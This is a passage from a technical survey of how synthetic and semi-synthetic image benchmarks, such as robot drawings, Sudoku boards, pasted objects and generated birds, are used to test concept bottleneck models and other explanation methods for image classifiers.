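FunnyBirds renders a bird again without its beak to find out what the beak contributes. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), the concepts are numbers inside the model, so a user can change them without rendering a new image. If the model predicts no stripes for a picture of a striped triangle, a user can set the value for stripes to 1, and the inference layer computes the class again. This is called concept correction, or an intervention, and is one of the main reasons for building CBMs.

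When a corrected model still gives the wrong class, a known labelling rule helps to locate the fault:

- If a concept was wrong, supplying its true value fixes the class.
- If a concept is missing from the model's list, no correction helps, but adding the concept to the list does.
- If the list is complete, every value is true and the class is still wrong, the architecture or its training is at fault.

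With photographs, a missing concept is hard to distinguish from a faulty architecture, because nobody knows whether the list is complete.

### Leakage

Most CBMs pass on a number between 0 and 1 for each concept, which can carry more information than a yes or no. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained CBMs on a synthetic task with two concepts, in which the class is "yes" if either concept is present. When training put little weight on predicting the concepts correctly, the model's number for the first concept followed the class more closely than it followed the concept.

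Suppose the value for the first concept is 0.9 when that concept is present, 0.4 when only the second is, and 0.1 when neither is. Rounded to 0 or 1, the value is always correct. But an inference layer can also get every class right by answering "yes" whenever the value is above 0.25. If a user sees the 0.4, confirms that the first concept is absent and sets the value to 0, the answer changes from a correct "yes" to a wrong "no".

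Label information carried beyond the concept's value is called leakage. The concept-to-label score measures it for concept i as

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

where cᵢ is the true value, ĉᵢ the model's number and y the class. H(y) is the uncertainty about the class in bits, and I is the mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If all four combinations of the two concepts are equally common, H(y) is 0.81 bits. The true first concept supplies 0.31 bits and the model's number all 0.81, so the score is 0.50/0.81 = 0.62. A model's score is the average over its concepts.

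A "hard" CBM avoids leakage by passing on only 0 or 1 for each concept. In "soft" CBMs, leakage has to be estimated. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested their measure in synthetic experiments where they could vary the conditions that cause leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compares how well simple classifiers predict the class from the model's concepts and from the true ones. If the model's concepts give better predictions, it counts the difference as leakage.

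Parisini and colleagues consider leakage a threat to interpretability. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that concept lists are usually incomplete, and that a model without a concept for scales can recognise reptiles only if the information gets through some other way. On this view, some leakage is benign as long as corrections still work. It is easier to test whether they work when researchers know exactly what the list lacks.

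### Glorps and Drents

Skirzyński and colleagues built a benchmark for testing concept bottleneck models from drawings of fictional robots, each of which is either a Glorp or a Drent. A robot has nine body parts with two main variants each. The foot variants are divided into ten subtypes (five pointy, five flat) and the hand variants into six, which gives 2⁷ × 10 × 6 = 7,680 robots. The drawings are only 32 × 32 pixels, so some parts are hard to see.

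The rule gives each robot a score. A closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears add 6 points each, and pointy feet add 8. Knees subtract 3 and elbows 2, and a constant of 16.5 is subtracted at the end. The robot is a Glorp with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−4.2 × score)).

A robot with three of the 6-point features, flat feet, and neither elbows nor knees scores 18 − 16.5 = 1.5 and is almost certainly a Glorp. Adding knees lowers the score to −1.5, which makes the robot almost certainly a Drent.

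Skirzyński and colleagues trained models on five concept sets:

- The true concepts are seven of the parts in the rule. Elbows are left out on purpose.
- The discovered concepts are what annotators might list after seeing a sample of robots. They replace "pointy or flat feet" with the six foot subtypes in the training pictures, for a total of 12.
- The machine-labelled concepts are the same 12, but with labels from CLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits an image.
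- A language model wrote the fourth set.
- CLIP picked single words for the fifth.

The table shows accuracy before correction and after the researchers supplied true values for all concepts. They did this only for robots where a correction was likely enough to change the answer. CEM, ProbCBM and ECBM are later architectures that pass more information to the class prediction than one number per concept.

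| Model | True concepts, before | After | Discovered, before | After | Machine-labelled, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 84.5% | 92.0% | 77.6% | 85.7% | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| CEM | 84.2% | 89.2% | 85.8% | 87.6% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| ProbCBM | 86.8% | 90.2% | 86.1% | 86.1% | 82.1% | 73.8% |
| ECBM | 87.3% | 91.0% | 74.0% | 84.3% | 83.8% | 72.9% |

An ordinary network without concepts reached 88%. The corrected CBM beat that by about four points with the true concepts, but stayed about two points below it with the discovered concepts, even after every correction.

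### Wrong concepts and missing ones

With the true concepts, much of the CBM's initial error comes from the knees, which it detects no better than chance. A corrector's usefulness therefore depends heavily on its accuracy about knees. Skirzyński and colleagues had a simulated expert and a language model correct the CBM, each right about 80% of the time. Over the true and discovered concept sets, the expert achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections and the language model 11%. The expert's errors were spread evenly, while the language model's answers about knees were no better than guesses. When the researchers swapped only the two correctors' answers about knees, the results swapped too.

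They also tested a restriction that a practitioner might impose, that knees must not count against being a Glorp. This made the CBM more accurate before correction, because it stopped using a concept it couldn't detect. But correcting every concept then raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 points instead of about 8. The restriction was a mistake, because knees do count against being a Glorp under the dataset's rule. It lowered training accuracy by just 1.5 points, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the mistake.

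The discovered concepts fail for a different reason. Four of the ten foot subtypes never appear in training, and 40% of the test robots have one of them. For these robots, all six foot concepts are correctly marked false, but those values don't indicate whether the feet are pointy. After all corrections, the CBM classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others.

We can use the rule to check whether the missing concept explains the whole gap. For example, robots with three 6-point features, flat feet and no knees are Glorps with a probability of 99.8% if they have no elbows and 11% if they have elbows. A model without the elbow concept does best by predicting "Glorp" for all of them, which is right 55% of the time. Repeating this for every combination of the seven true concepts, with all robots equally common, gives a maximum accuracy of 93.0%. If foot shape is also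 missing, the maximum is 77.4%.

The CBM's 77% on unseen feet is therefore about as good as its concepts allow, so the errors come from the concept list rather than the inference layer. The list also accounts for most of the errors that remain with the true concepts, where the CBM reached 92.0% out of a possible 93.0%. A model that also had elbows as a concept could reach 99%.

### Why the other architectures don't make up for it

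The three later architectures could in principle get the foot shape from the image, but none beat the ordinary network with discovered concepts. Because Skirzyński and colleagues knew which concept was missing, they could look for it inside the models.

CEM represents each concept by a learned vector instead of a single number. A linear classifier fitted to the vectors of robots with unseen feet recovered the foot shape with at least 99% accuracy. A classifier fitted to robots with familiar feet was 30–90% accurate on the unseen ones, depending on the training run. The vectors therefore represent the unseen foot shapes, but in a form that a model trained on familiar feet can't use reliably.

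ProbCBM replaces a corrected concept with one of two learned vectors, for "present" or "absent". Training fits these vectors to the concept detector. If the detector can't recognise the concept, the vectors end up nearly identical, so the correction removes the information the model extracted from the image and adds almost none.

A second labelling rule isolates this fault. It uses only mouth, feet and knees, which are all in the list, and labels 87.5% of robots as Glorps. With up to one correction per robot, ProbCBM's accuracy stayed at 87.5%, the same as always answering "Glorp", while the CBM's rose from 83.9% to 95.2%. The architecture is the likely cause, because no concept was missing and the corrections were accurate.

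ECBM uses one encoding of the image both to detect concepts and to predict the class. When the researchers retrained it without concept training, it became about eight points more accurate before any correction. They conclude that learning incomplete concepts makes the encoding less informative. The retraining removed all concept learning, so this result alone doesn't show that incompleteness was the problem. ECBM scored 87.3% with the true concepts and 74.0% with the discovered ones, which suggests that incompleteness was the problem, although the discovered list is also longer and more detailed.

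These results only partly support Espinosa Zarlenga, who also led the work that introduced CEM. Before correction, CEM was eight points more accurate than the CBM with discovered concepts, so extra information does help when the concept list is incomplete. After all corrections, CEM's advantage was two points, and with the true concepts the CBM was more accurate.

### Correcting a model with its own answers

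Correcting concepts to their true values made most models trained on machine-labelled concepts less accurate. The model may have learned a different meaning for "antennae" from CLIP's labels, which would make the true value the wrong input, or the cause may be leakage. To separate the two, Skirzyński and colleagues corrected each model with its own answers. For example, if the model gave 0.7 for antennae, they replaced that score with the value for a user's "yes". The yes-or-no answer for each concept stays the same, so any loss of accuracy must come from losing the information in the exact score.

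The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots that the researchers corrected.

| Model | True concepts, own answers | True concepts, true values | Machine-labelled, own answers | Machine-labelled, true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.0 | +25.4 | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| CEM | −16.4 | +18.0 | −3.6 | −1.0 |
| ProbCBM | −15.3 | +3.2 | −13.8 | −9.7 |
| ECBM | −11.2 | −1.6 | −44.5 | −43.2 |

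With machine-labelled concepts, the models' own rounded answers did about as much damage as the true ones, so wrong meanings can't be the main cause. Skirzyński and colleagues attribute the damage to leakage. This is probably mostly right, but rounding also removes legitimate information. A value of 0.55 gives the inference layer a measure of the detector's uncertainty about the antennae, and replacing it with "yes" discards that information even if nothing has leaked.

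The test also complements the concept-to-label score. With discovered concepts, the CBM scored 0.052 in one training run, but its accuracy didn't change when it used its own answers. Its concept numbers carried extra information about the class, but the inference layer apparently didn't use it. ECBM had the lowest score, 0.002, because before any correction it predicts the class from the image without using the concepts. A low leakage score therefore doesn't show that the prediction depends on the concepts.

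Automated labels also did harm on photographs. On a skin lesion dataset, correcting all the concepts raised a CBM's accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8% when clinicians had labelled them. When CLIP had labelled them, accuracy fell from 69.7% to 60.0% after up to two corrections per image and was still slightly below its starting point after all of them. On 25 species from the bird dataset CUB-200, correcting every CLIP-labelled concept reduced accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5%, though this result comes from a single training run.

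### Sudoku boards

The second benchmark tests automation. A model classifies completed Sudoku boards as valid or invalid, and may leave boards to a person when its confidence is low. There are 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and each is true if that group contains every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. A board is valid if and only if all 27 concepts are true.

This makes the model prone to rejecting valid boards. If each concept is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, a valid board passes with probability 0.99²⁷ = 0.762, so the model rejects about 24% of valid boards. It rarely accepts invalid boards, because they violate at least two constraints and the model would have to miss every violation, which happens at most once in 10,000 invalid boards.

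Skirzyński and colleagues rendered 1,000 boards with handwritten digits at 50 and at 10 pixels per cell. Concept accuracy was 97.5% at the higher resolution and 92.3% at the lower. If concept errors were independent, 50% of boards at the higher resolution and 89% at the lower would have at least one wrong concept, but the actual figures were 25.4% and 58.7%. Errors cluster because the model reads the digits first, and one misread digit can affect a row, a column and a block. Assuming independent errors in the 81 digits instead, at the measured rates of 0.3% and 1.1%, gives about 22% and 59%, much closer to the actual figures.

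The models labelled only the boards on which they were confident enough to reach a target of 99% accuracy. The benchmark measures the work saved, which is the share of boards the model labels minus the average share of concepts a person checks. If a model labels 90% of boards and a person checks 3 of the 27 concepts on every fifth board, the work saved is 90% − 0.2 × 3/27 = 87.8%.

| Model | 50 pixels, no checks | Up to 3 checks | All concepts | 10 pixels, no checks | Up to 3 checks | All concepts |
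|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 79.8% | 81.9% | 74.5% | 58.8% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| CEM | 72.5% | 80.5% | 86.1% | 36.4% | 41.6% | 53.4% |
| ProbCBM | 79.5% | 80.3% | 80.5% | 39.6% | 40.5% | 26.5% |
| ECBM | 53.1% | 67.1% | 58.0% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 43.4% |
| Ordinary network | 2.6% | – | – | 4.3% | – | – |

Every concept-based model saved less work at the lower resolution. Many of these averages have standard errors of around ten points, so most differences between architectures are weak evidence that one is better than another. The gap to the ordinary network is far too large to be due to chance, but the comparison isn't quite even because the CBM's detectors group the digits by row, column and block, which builds in part of the rule.

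At 50 pixels, 42% of the boards the CBM had left to a person remained undecided even after all 27 concepts had been checked, although their true values determine the answer. Given those values, the CBM assigned boards with two violations a 0.89 probability of being valid, when the rule makes it zero. This is a fault in the learned inference layer. A developer who knows the rule can write it into the model instead, and in a separate experiment this made a CBM immune to wrong training labels. With 30% of the labels flipped, a CBM with a learned inference layer lost about five points of accuracy and the ordinary network lost about twenty.

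### What CBM-Bench measures on photographs

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) instead scores existing models mainly on CUB-200, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, three photograph collections with annotated concepts and outlines. Its measures for models trained with concept labels include leakage, purity (whether each true concept matches one predicted concept much better than any other), and how much of a concept's heat map falls inside that concept's outline.

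The most striking result comes from PartImageNet, which has just 40 concepts, such as "quadruped head", for 158 classes. All the models predicted the concepts with 98–99% accuracy, but hard models classified only 9–10% of images correctly, while soft models classified 71–75% correctly. A classifier given the true concepts reached about 12%. The soft models must therefore get most of their accuracy from information that the concepts don't contain. This is leakage caused by missing concepts, as the robot results would lead us to expect, and the true annotations were enough to detect it without a written rule. A generator could test this explanation by adding the missing concepts one at a time and measuring whether leakage falls.

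The exact labels of a generated dataset would also make leakage scores easier to trust, because these scores compare the model's concept predictions with the annotations. If annotators made random mistakes, the predictions of a model that recognises the concept correctly can contain more information about the class than the annotations do, and the model will appear to leak.

The heat-map results are harder to interpret because the scores depend on the size of the part and the heat-map method. With Grad-CAM, average scores were 26–40% on CUB-200, 11–17% on PartImageNet and 6–7% on Pascal-Part. Alshami and colleagues conclude that the models locate concepts poorly. A map spread evenly over the picture would score the share of the picture that the part covers. Averaging the part sizes they list gives about 7% for PartImageNet and 5% for Pascal-Part, so the Pascal-Part maps are barely better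 than an evenly spread one. On CUB-200, Guided Grad-CAM gave 53–68% for the same models and ranked them differently.

Either the models use the wrong parts of the image or the maps are inaccurate about which parts they use. With rendered birds, researchers could remove the part a concept describes and see whether the concept's value changes. That would test the maps, but it wouldn't show how often models trained on photographs rely on a bird's surroundings or on what is typical of its species. Measuring that requires real images, or at least realistic ones such as the edited birds in SUB, on which Alshami and colleagues also tested their models.

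The "intervention risk" combines leakage, purity and the heat-map score, and is meant to indicate how unreliable corrections would be. It is a rule of thumb, whereas the robot benchmark directly measures what corrections do.

Alshami and colleagues write that their suite doesn't give a single ranking, and Skirzyński and colleagues say their benchmarks are meant to diagnose models, not rank them. The robot results show why, since the CBM was the best corrected model with the true concepts but third of four with the discovered ones. Results also depend on the labelling rule. In version 0.1.5 of the public software package, *Concept Benchmark* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026), the default rule uses only mouth, feet and knees, and a sample CBM improves from 86.7% to 97.7% with corrections. According to the package's description, a Glorp must have knees, but the default weights count knees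 against that label. The correct answers for testing explanations on these robots therefore come from the weights, not the description.

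## From drawn shapes to realistic images and human users

The main objection to synthetic datasets is that results on drawings, such as cartoon robots or striped triangles, may not apply to the images people care about. A method that works on drawings may fail on photographs, where concepts overlap and vary in appearance, and where backgrounds help predict the class.

A method that does poorly on drawn shapes may do better on photographs. Principal component analysis (PCA) does poorly on the 15-shape dataset for concept discovery, partly because all the shapes are equally common. Photographs remove that obstacle because some concepts appear in them much more often than others, but they may not meet PCA's other requirements.

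Several teams have tried to make the images more realistic without losing control of the concepts, but each attempt has left them knowing less about the right answer.

### Objects pasted into scenes

In an early attempt, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them at random positions into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Their dataset, BAM (also known as BIM), has 100,000 pictures, with 1,000 for each pairing of 10 kinds of object and 10 kinds of scene. Each picture has an object label and a scene label, so they could train one network to classify pictures by object and another to classify them by scene.

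They claim only that objects matter more to the object network than to the scene network; they don't know how important a dog is to either. They checked this claim by removing the objects and the scenes in turn. Without the objects, the object network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, about chance with ten classes, while the scene network's was 95.5%. With a grey background instead of the scene, the object network's accuracy was 93.1% and the scene network's was 9.8%.

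An explanation method should therefore give objects more importance in the object network. The model contrast score is an object's importance in the object network minus its importance in the scene network. If a heat map gives the dog's pixels an average of 0.6 for the object network and 0.2 for the scene network, the score is 0.4. TCAV scores also lie between 0 and 1, so TCAV could be included in the comparison. It had the highest contrast, just ahead of Grad-CAM.

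Yang and Kim also trained ten scene networks, varying the number of scene classes with dogs in their pictures from one to ten. They expected the dog to matter less as it appeared in more classes. Removing it from pictures of bamboo forests lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points when dogs appeared in up to six classes, and by at most 2 points when they appeared in seven or more. TCAV's contrast scores had the highest correlation with these drops. But the drops mostly fall into two groups instead of shrinking gradually, so a method can get a high correlation just by telling the two groups of networks apart.

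Nicolson and colleagues object that real images make it hard to establish how concepts relate to a network's predictions, or how similar two concepts should be. They conclude that BAM can't show whether a network uses a concept or how it represents correlated ones. The first claim seems too strong, since a network whose accuracy drops to chance without the objects must use them. But BAM doesn't show whether the network uses a dog's fur, ears or outline.

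### Features planted in photographs

The scene network may also have failed on grey backgrounds because they look nothing like its training pictures. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) makes this criticism. It instead plants a feature in the pictures and makes everything else in them a poor guide to the label, so that only the planted feature can explain high accuracy.

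They start with photographs of two bird species. Each picture keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the other species' label. A network that uses only the bird has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). Next they add a feature, such as a watermark, to the pictures that now have one of the two labels. If r = 0.8 and a network reaches 95% accuracy, it must use the watermark for some of its answers. If r = 0.5, the species doesn't help predict the label, and a nearly perfect network relies almost entirely on the watermark. The chance of guessing 95% of 200 test labels correctly is less than 1 in 10⁴³, so luck can't explain such accuracy.

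The ground truth for a heat map is the region where the planted feature can appear, even in pictures without the feature, because the absence of a feature such as a watermark is also evidence. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with r = 0.5 and five kinds of planted feature, including blurred edges and stripes of noise. For the roughly 70 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, a good heat map should place nearly all of its importance inside the region.

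None of the five methods did so consistently. SHAP did best, putting 69% of the importance inside regions that covered 40% of the picture on average. An evenly spread map would put 40% there. The methods often found a watermark more easily than the absence of one, so a heat map may mislead people about why a network gave the default answer.

For r above 0.5, a network can combine the bird with the planted feature, so the feature's correct share of the importance becomes a range. One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which averages what the feature adds on its own and what it adds to the bird. For a perfect network, the feature alone raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1, and adding it to the bird raises accuracy by at least 1 − r. Its Shapley value is therefore at least (0.5 + 1 − r)/2 out of a total gain of 0.5, which is a share of at least 1.5 − r. If r = 0.8, the watermark should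 get at least 70% of the importance. The share SHAP gave to watermarks fell as r rose, as expected. The other features showed no such trend, although SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values.

We can be much surer of what the network uses with this approach than with BAM, and the pixels are mostly real. But the labels no longer have much to do with birds. The planted features are also artefacts with a fixed place in the picture, whereas a network for identifying birds would have to recognise properties such as a spotted breast.

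### Birds with the wrong crown

Text-to-image models can change such properties in realistic pictures. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) used one to generate birds with an attribute their species lacks, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) trained on CUB-200 bird photographs may have learned only that blue jays have blue crowns. Ordinary test photographs can't reveal this, because the blue jays in them do have blue crowns.

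The image generator starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step. When asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown, it tends to produce an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generate two pictures from the same noise, one with this prompt and one with a prompt for any bird with a yellow crown. At each step, a program compares the noise that the model predicts for the two pictures. It averages the predictions where they are most similar and leaves them alone elsewhere. The share of values it averages starts at 100% and then falls according to

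η = ((t − t₀) / (t₁ − t₀))¹⁰,

where t runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished picture. For colours and shapes, t₁ is 0.9 and t₀ is 0.2, so the share is 35% at t = 0.83 and only 0.1% at t = 0.55. The two pictures thus develop together at first and almost independently later. Bader and colleagues keep the blue jay and discard the other bird.

For each of 1,485 combinations of species and attribute, they generated 500 pictures of altered birds, asked another AI model to identify the attribute in each, and kept the 50 pictures it labeled correctly with the highest confidence. People then checked samples and removed unreliable combinations, leaving 38,400 pictures covering 33 species, 32 attributes and 768 combinations.

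The table shows how often models trained on CUB-200 detected the new attribute and how often they correctly rejected the old one. The last column gives their accuracy on photographs for the attributes used in SUB.

| | New attribute detected | Old attribute rejected | Average of the two | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, modules trained separately | 40.8% | 51.6% | 46.2% | 95.9% |
| CBM, modules trained together | 34.3% | 54.0% | 44.2% | 96.1% |
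| CBM, one network per concept | 0.4% | 100.0% | 50.2% | 78.3% |
| CEM | 45.7% | 87.2% | 66.5% | 77.9% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 95.4% | – |

Bader and colleagues stress that every model detected the new attribute less than half the time, which is worse than chance. That comparison is a little unfair, because a model that always answers no would never detect the new attribute but would always reject the old one. The average of the two columns is a fairer measure, since always answering no and guessing at random both score 50%. By this measure the three CBMs are no better than chance, but CEM is clearly better.

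The training labels are one possible cause. CBMs usually learn from one set of labels per species, so the labelled crown colour never varies within a species. But when Bader and colleagues trained the first CBM in the table on labels for individual photographs, it still detected only 32.8% of new attributes and rejected 73.6% of old ones.

Another possible cause is that the generated pictures differ from the images the models were trained on. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Bader and colleagues generated 20 unaltered pictures of every species in CUB-200 and kept only the 33 species for which a standard bird classifier, trained on CUB-200, recognised all 20. Testing the CBMs on unaltered generated birds would be a more direct check.

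Larger models trained on images and text, such as CLIP, also did poorly. When choosing among the possible values of an attribute, they picked the new value 39–47% of the time and the old value 18–27% of the time. Chance was 9%, and people picked the new value 92% of the time.

### What else did the generator change?

When asked for a red triangle, the Elements program draws one and changes nothing else, but an image generator may leave out a requested attribute or change something it wasn't asked to.

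For SUB, the more serious risk is that an image lacks the attribute in its label, but this appears to be rare. In the human check, 98.9% of the labels were correct, so wrong labels can't explain why models missed more than half of the new attributes. Accidental changes elsewhere in the picture matter less, because a change to the tail doesn't make the label "yellow crown" wrong. But if researchers remove a concept to measure its effect on the class, any accidental change can affect the result.

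Astolfi examined generated pictures as probe images for 41 concepts, using three generators and four networks trained on ImageNet. There were four tests:

- Concept vectors from generated and real images had an average cosine similarity of 0.54 to 0.59, depending on the generator. For "honeycombed" it was 0.71 to 0.87, and for "cast iron" only 0.16 to 0.31.
- Vectors from two small sets of generated images were more alike than vectors from two equally small sets of real ones, which suggests that the generated images were less varied.
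- The importance scores for a related class, such as "waffle iron" for cast iron, differed by about 0.04 on average between generated and real concept images.
- When an image editor removed the concept from the class images, the scores fell by an average of 0.031 with real concept images and 0.013 to 0.016 with generated ones.

A similarity of 0.54 looks high beside the 0.08 that Ramaswamy and colleagues found between vectors from two collections of photographs. However, Astolfi subtracted average activations and used the same negative images for both vectors, which makes them more alike, as in the melanoma example. The difference of 0.04 in importance looks small, but it is larger than the average effect of removing the concept altogether. (The comparison is rough, because the 0.04 ignores the direction of each difference.)

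The removal test relies on a second generative model to erase grass, plastic and even roundness from pictures of golf balls. Astolfi checked the edits by comparing the fall in importance with the fall in the network's probability for the class, and found a rank correlation of 0.656. This is somewhat reassuring, but an edit that spoiled the whole picture could also lower both importance and probability.

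None of the tests shows that the vectors from photographs are correct. Photographs of cast iron often show pans and stoves, and the vector may encode those as well. To find out which images give better vectors, researchers would need a network whose use of the concept they already know.

### People looking for a network's biases

A faithful explanation is of little use if people draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) used Two4Two, a generator that renders two imaginary animals made of blocks, to test whether people do. Peeky has one pair of legs moved inwards, and Stretchy has that pair moved outwards. The researchers avoided pasted pictures like BAM's because participants would easily suspect the background.

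The legs nearly always identify the animal, except in a narrow middle range. Colour helps there because Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue. Clear Stretchies also tend to have rounder blocks, but block shape adds no information in the ambiguous cases. Background and posture are unrelated to the class.

Sixt and colleagues then measured what their trained network used by changing one attribute at a time. Changing the legs reversed the network's answer in 41.7% of cases, colour in 7.1%, block shape in 3.9%, bending of the body in 3.6% and background in 2.6%. Shape and bending reversed the answer about equally often, but in a linear fit, changes in shape explained 31% of the variance in the output change, while bending explained none because it moved the output in no consistent direction. Counting shape as relevant and bending as irrelevant is reasonable, but it depends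 on how one defines "relevant".

In the main study, 240 people each saw one of three explanations and judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. The simplest explanation was a grid of 50 pictures, sorted by the network's output. Another showed counterfactuals, which are pictures altered step by step to change the output. The third showed automatically discovered concepts, each with five example pictures and highlighted regions. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task or pasted in their answers, the researchers analysed 192 responses. The table shows the share of correct answers.

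| Attribute | Correct answer | Grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | relevant | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The overall difference between the grid and the counterfactuals was not significant. Participants did far worse with the concepts than with the grid, and worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so the concepts must have misled them. They expected a relevant attribute to be highlighted completely and consistently, but one participant complained that every picture had at least the whole animal highlighted. Highlighting the whole animal can't show whether its colour or its shape matters. It should still have suggested that the background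 was irrelevant, so the 18.6% is puzzling.

This is strong evidence against one way of presenting one discovery method. It is weaker evidence about TCAV, where the analyst names the concept in advance. The five concepts shown were also only weakly correlated with the network's output (0.21 to 0.34), so even someone who interpreted them perfectly might not have learned much.

The counterfactuals changed the background slightly, a problem they shared with other generated images. The background changed by 0.045 on a scale on which the legs changed by 0.662. Of the 21 participants who wrote that they had noticed the change, 12 concluded that the background was relevant.

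### When results carry over

Yang and Kim acknowledge that a method can do well on BAM and still fail on real images, but argue that a method that fails an easier test will probably fail a harder one. Sixt and colleagues argue more cautiously that a method that does poorly on Two4Two would probably also do poorly on natural images whose features overlap. This condition matters because PCA's trouble with equally common shapes may not recur in photographs, whereas highlighted regions can't separate colour from shape in any image.

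The best evidence for transfer comes from failures with a known cause. Nicolson and colleagues' proof about concept vectors in different layers holds for any images, and they found contradictory scores in both Elements and ImageNet. For 5.5% of the concept-class pairs in Elements and 2.1% of those tested on ImageNet, half the layers gave one direction for the concept's influence and half gave the opposite. Heidemann and colleagues' rendered shapes showed that models may not learn correlated concepts separately, and SUB shows what looks like the same failure in realistic birds. Machine-made concept labels made corrections harmful in Skirzyński and colleagues' robot images and in photographs of skin lesions and birds.

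The evidence from FunnyBirds is weaker. Hesse and colleagues tried versions with real backgrounds and textured parts, but their results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore these additions. In photographs, the background often helps predict the species, so a network is likely to learn to use it. Random real backgrounds make the pictures look more natural but don't add the difficulty of a predictive background.

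Hesse and colleagues also note that their criticism of ProtoPNet agrees with *HIVE* (2022), a study with human participants by Sunnie Kim, Nicole Meister and colleagues. In both studies, the image patches that ProtoPNet treats as similar often didn't look similar in any way that makes sense to people. The count of mismatched bird parts supports this finding. Hesse and colleagues also linked ProtoPNet's very low score for ranking parts to *HIVE*, but that score isn't supporting evidence because it came from an error in the code.

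Good results are harder to transfer, and a more realistic test isn't always more difficult. TCAV had the best contrast on BAM, yet on the much simpler Elements pictures it gave red a high score for "striped triangles" when only triangles could be red. The main BAM dataset couldn't have revealed this problem because every object appears equally often in every scene.

Hesse and colleagues propose testing new methods on both FunnyBirds and natural images. This is sensible, but if the results conflict, the tests on natural images usually have no known correct answer to check against. Zhou and colleagues suggest that before explaining the real network, developers train another that is certain to use a known feature and check that their method finds it. A hospital could do this by adding a watermark to its own skin photographs. This would test the method on the right kind of image and network,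 although a method that finds a watermark may still miss an irregular blood vessel.
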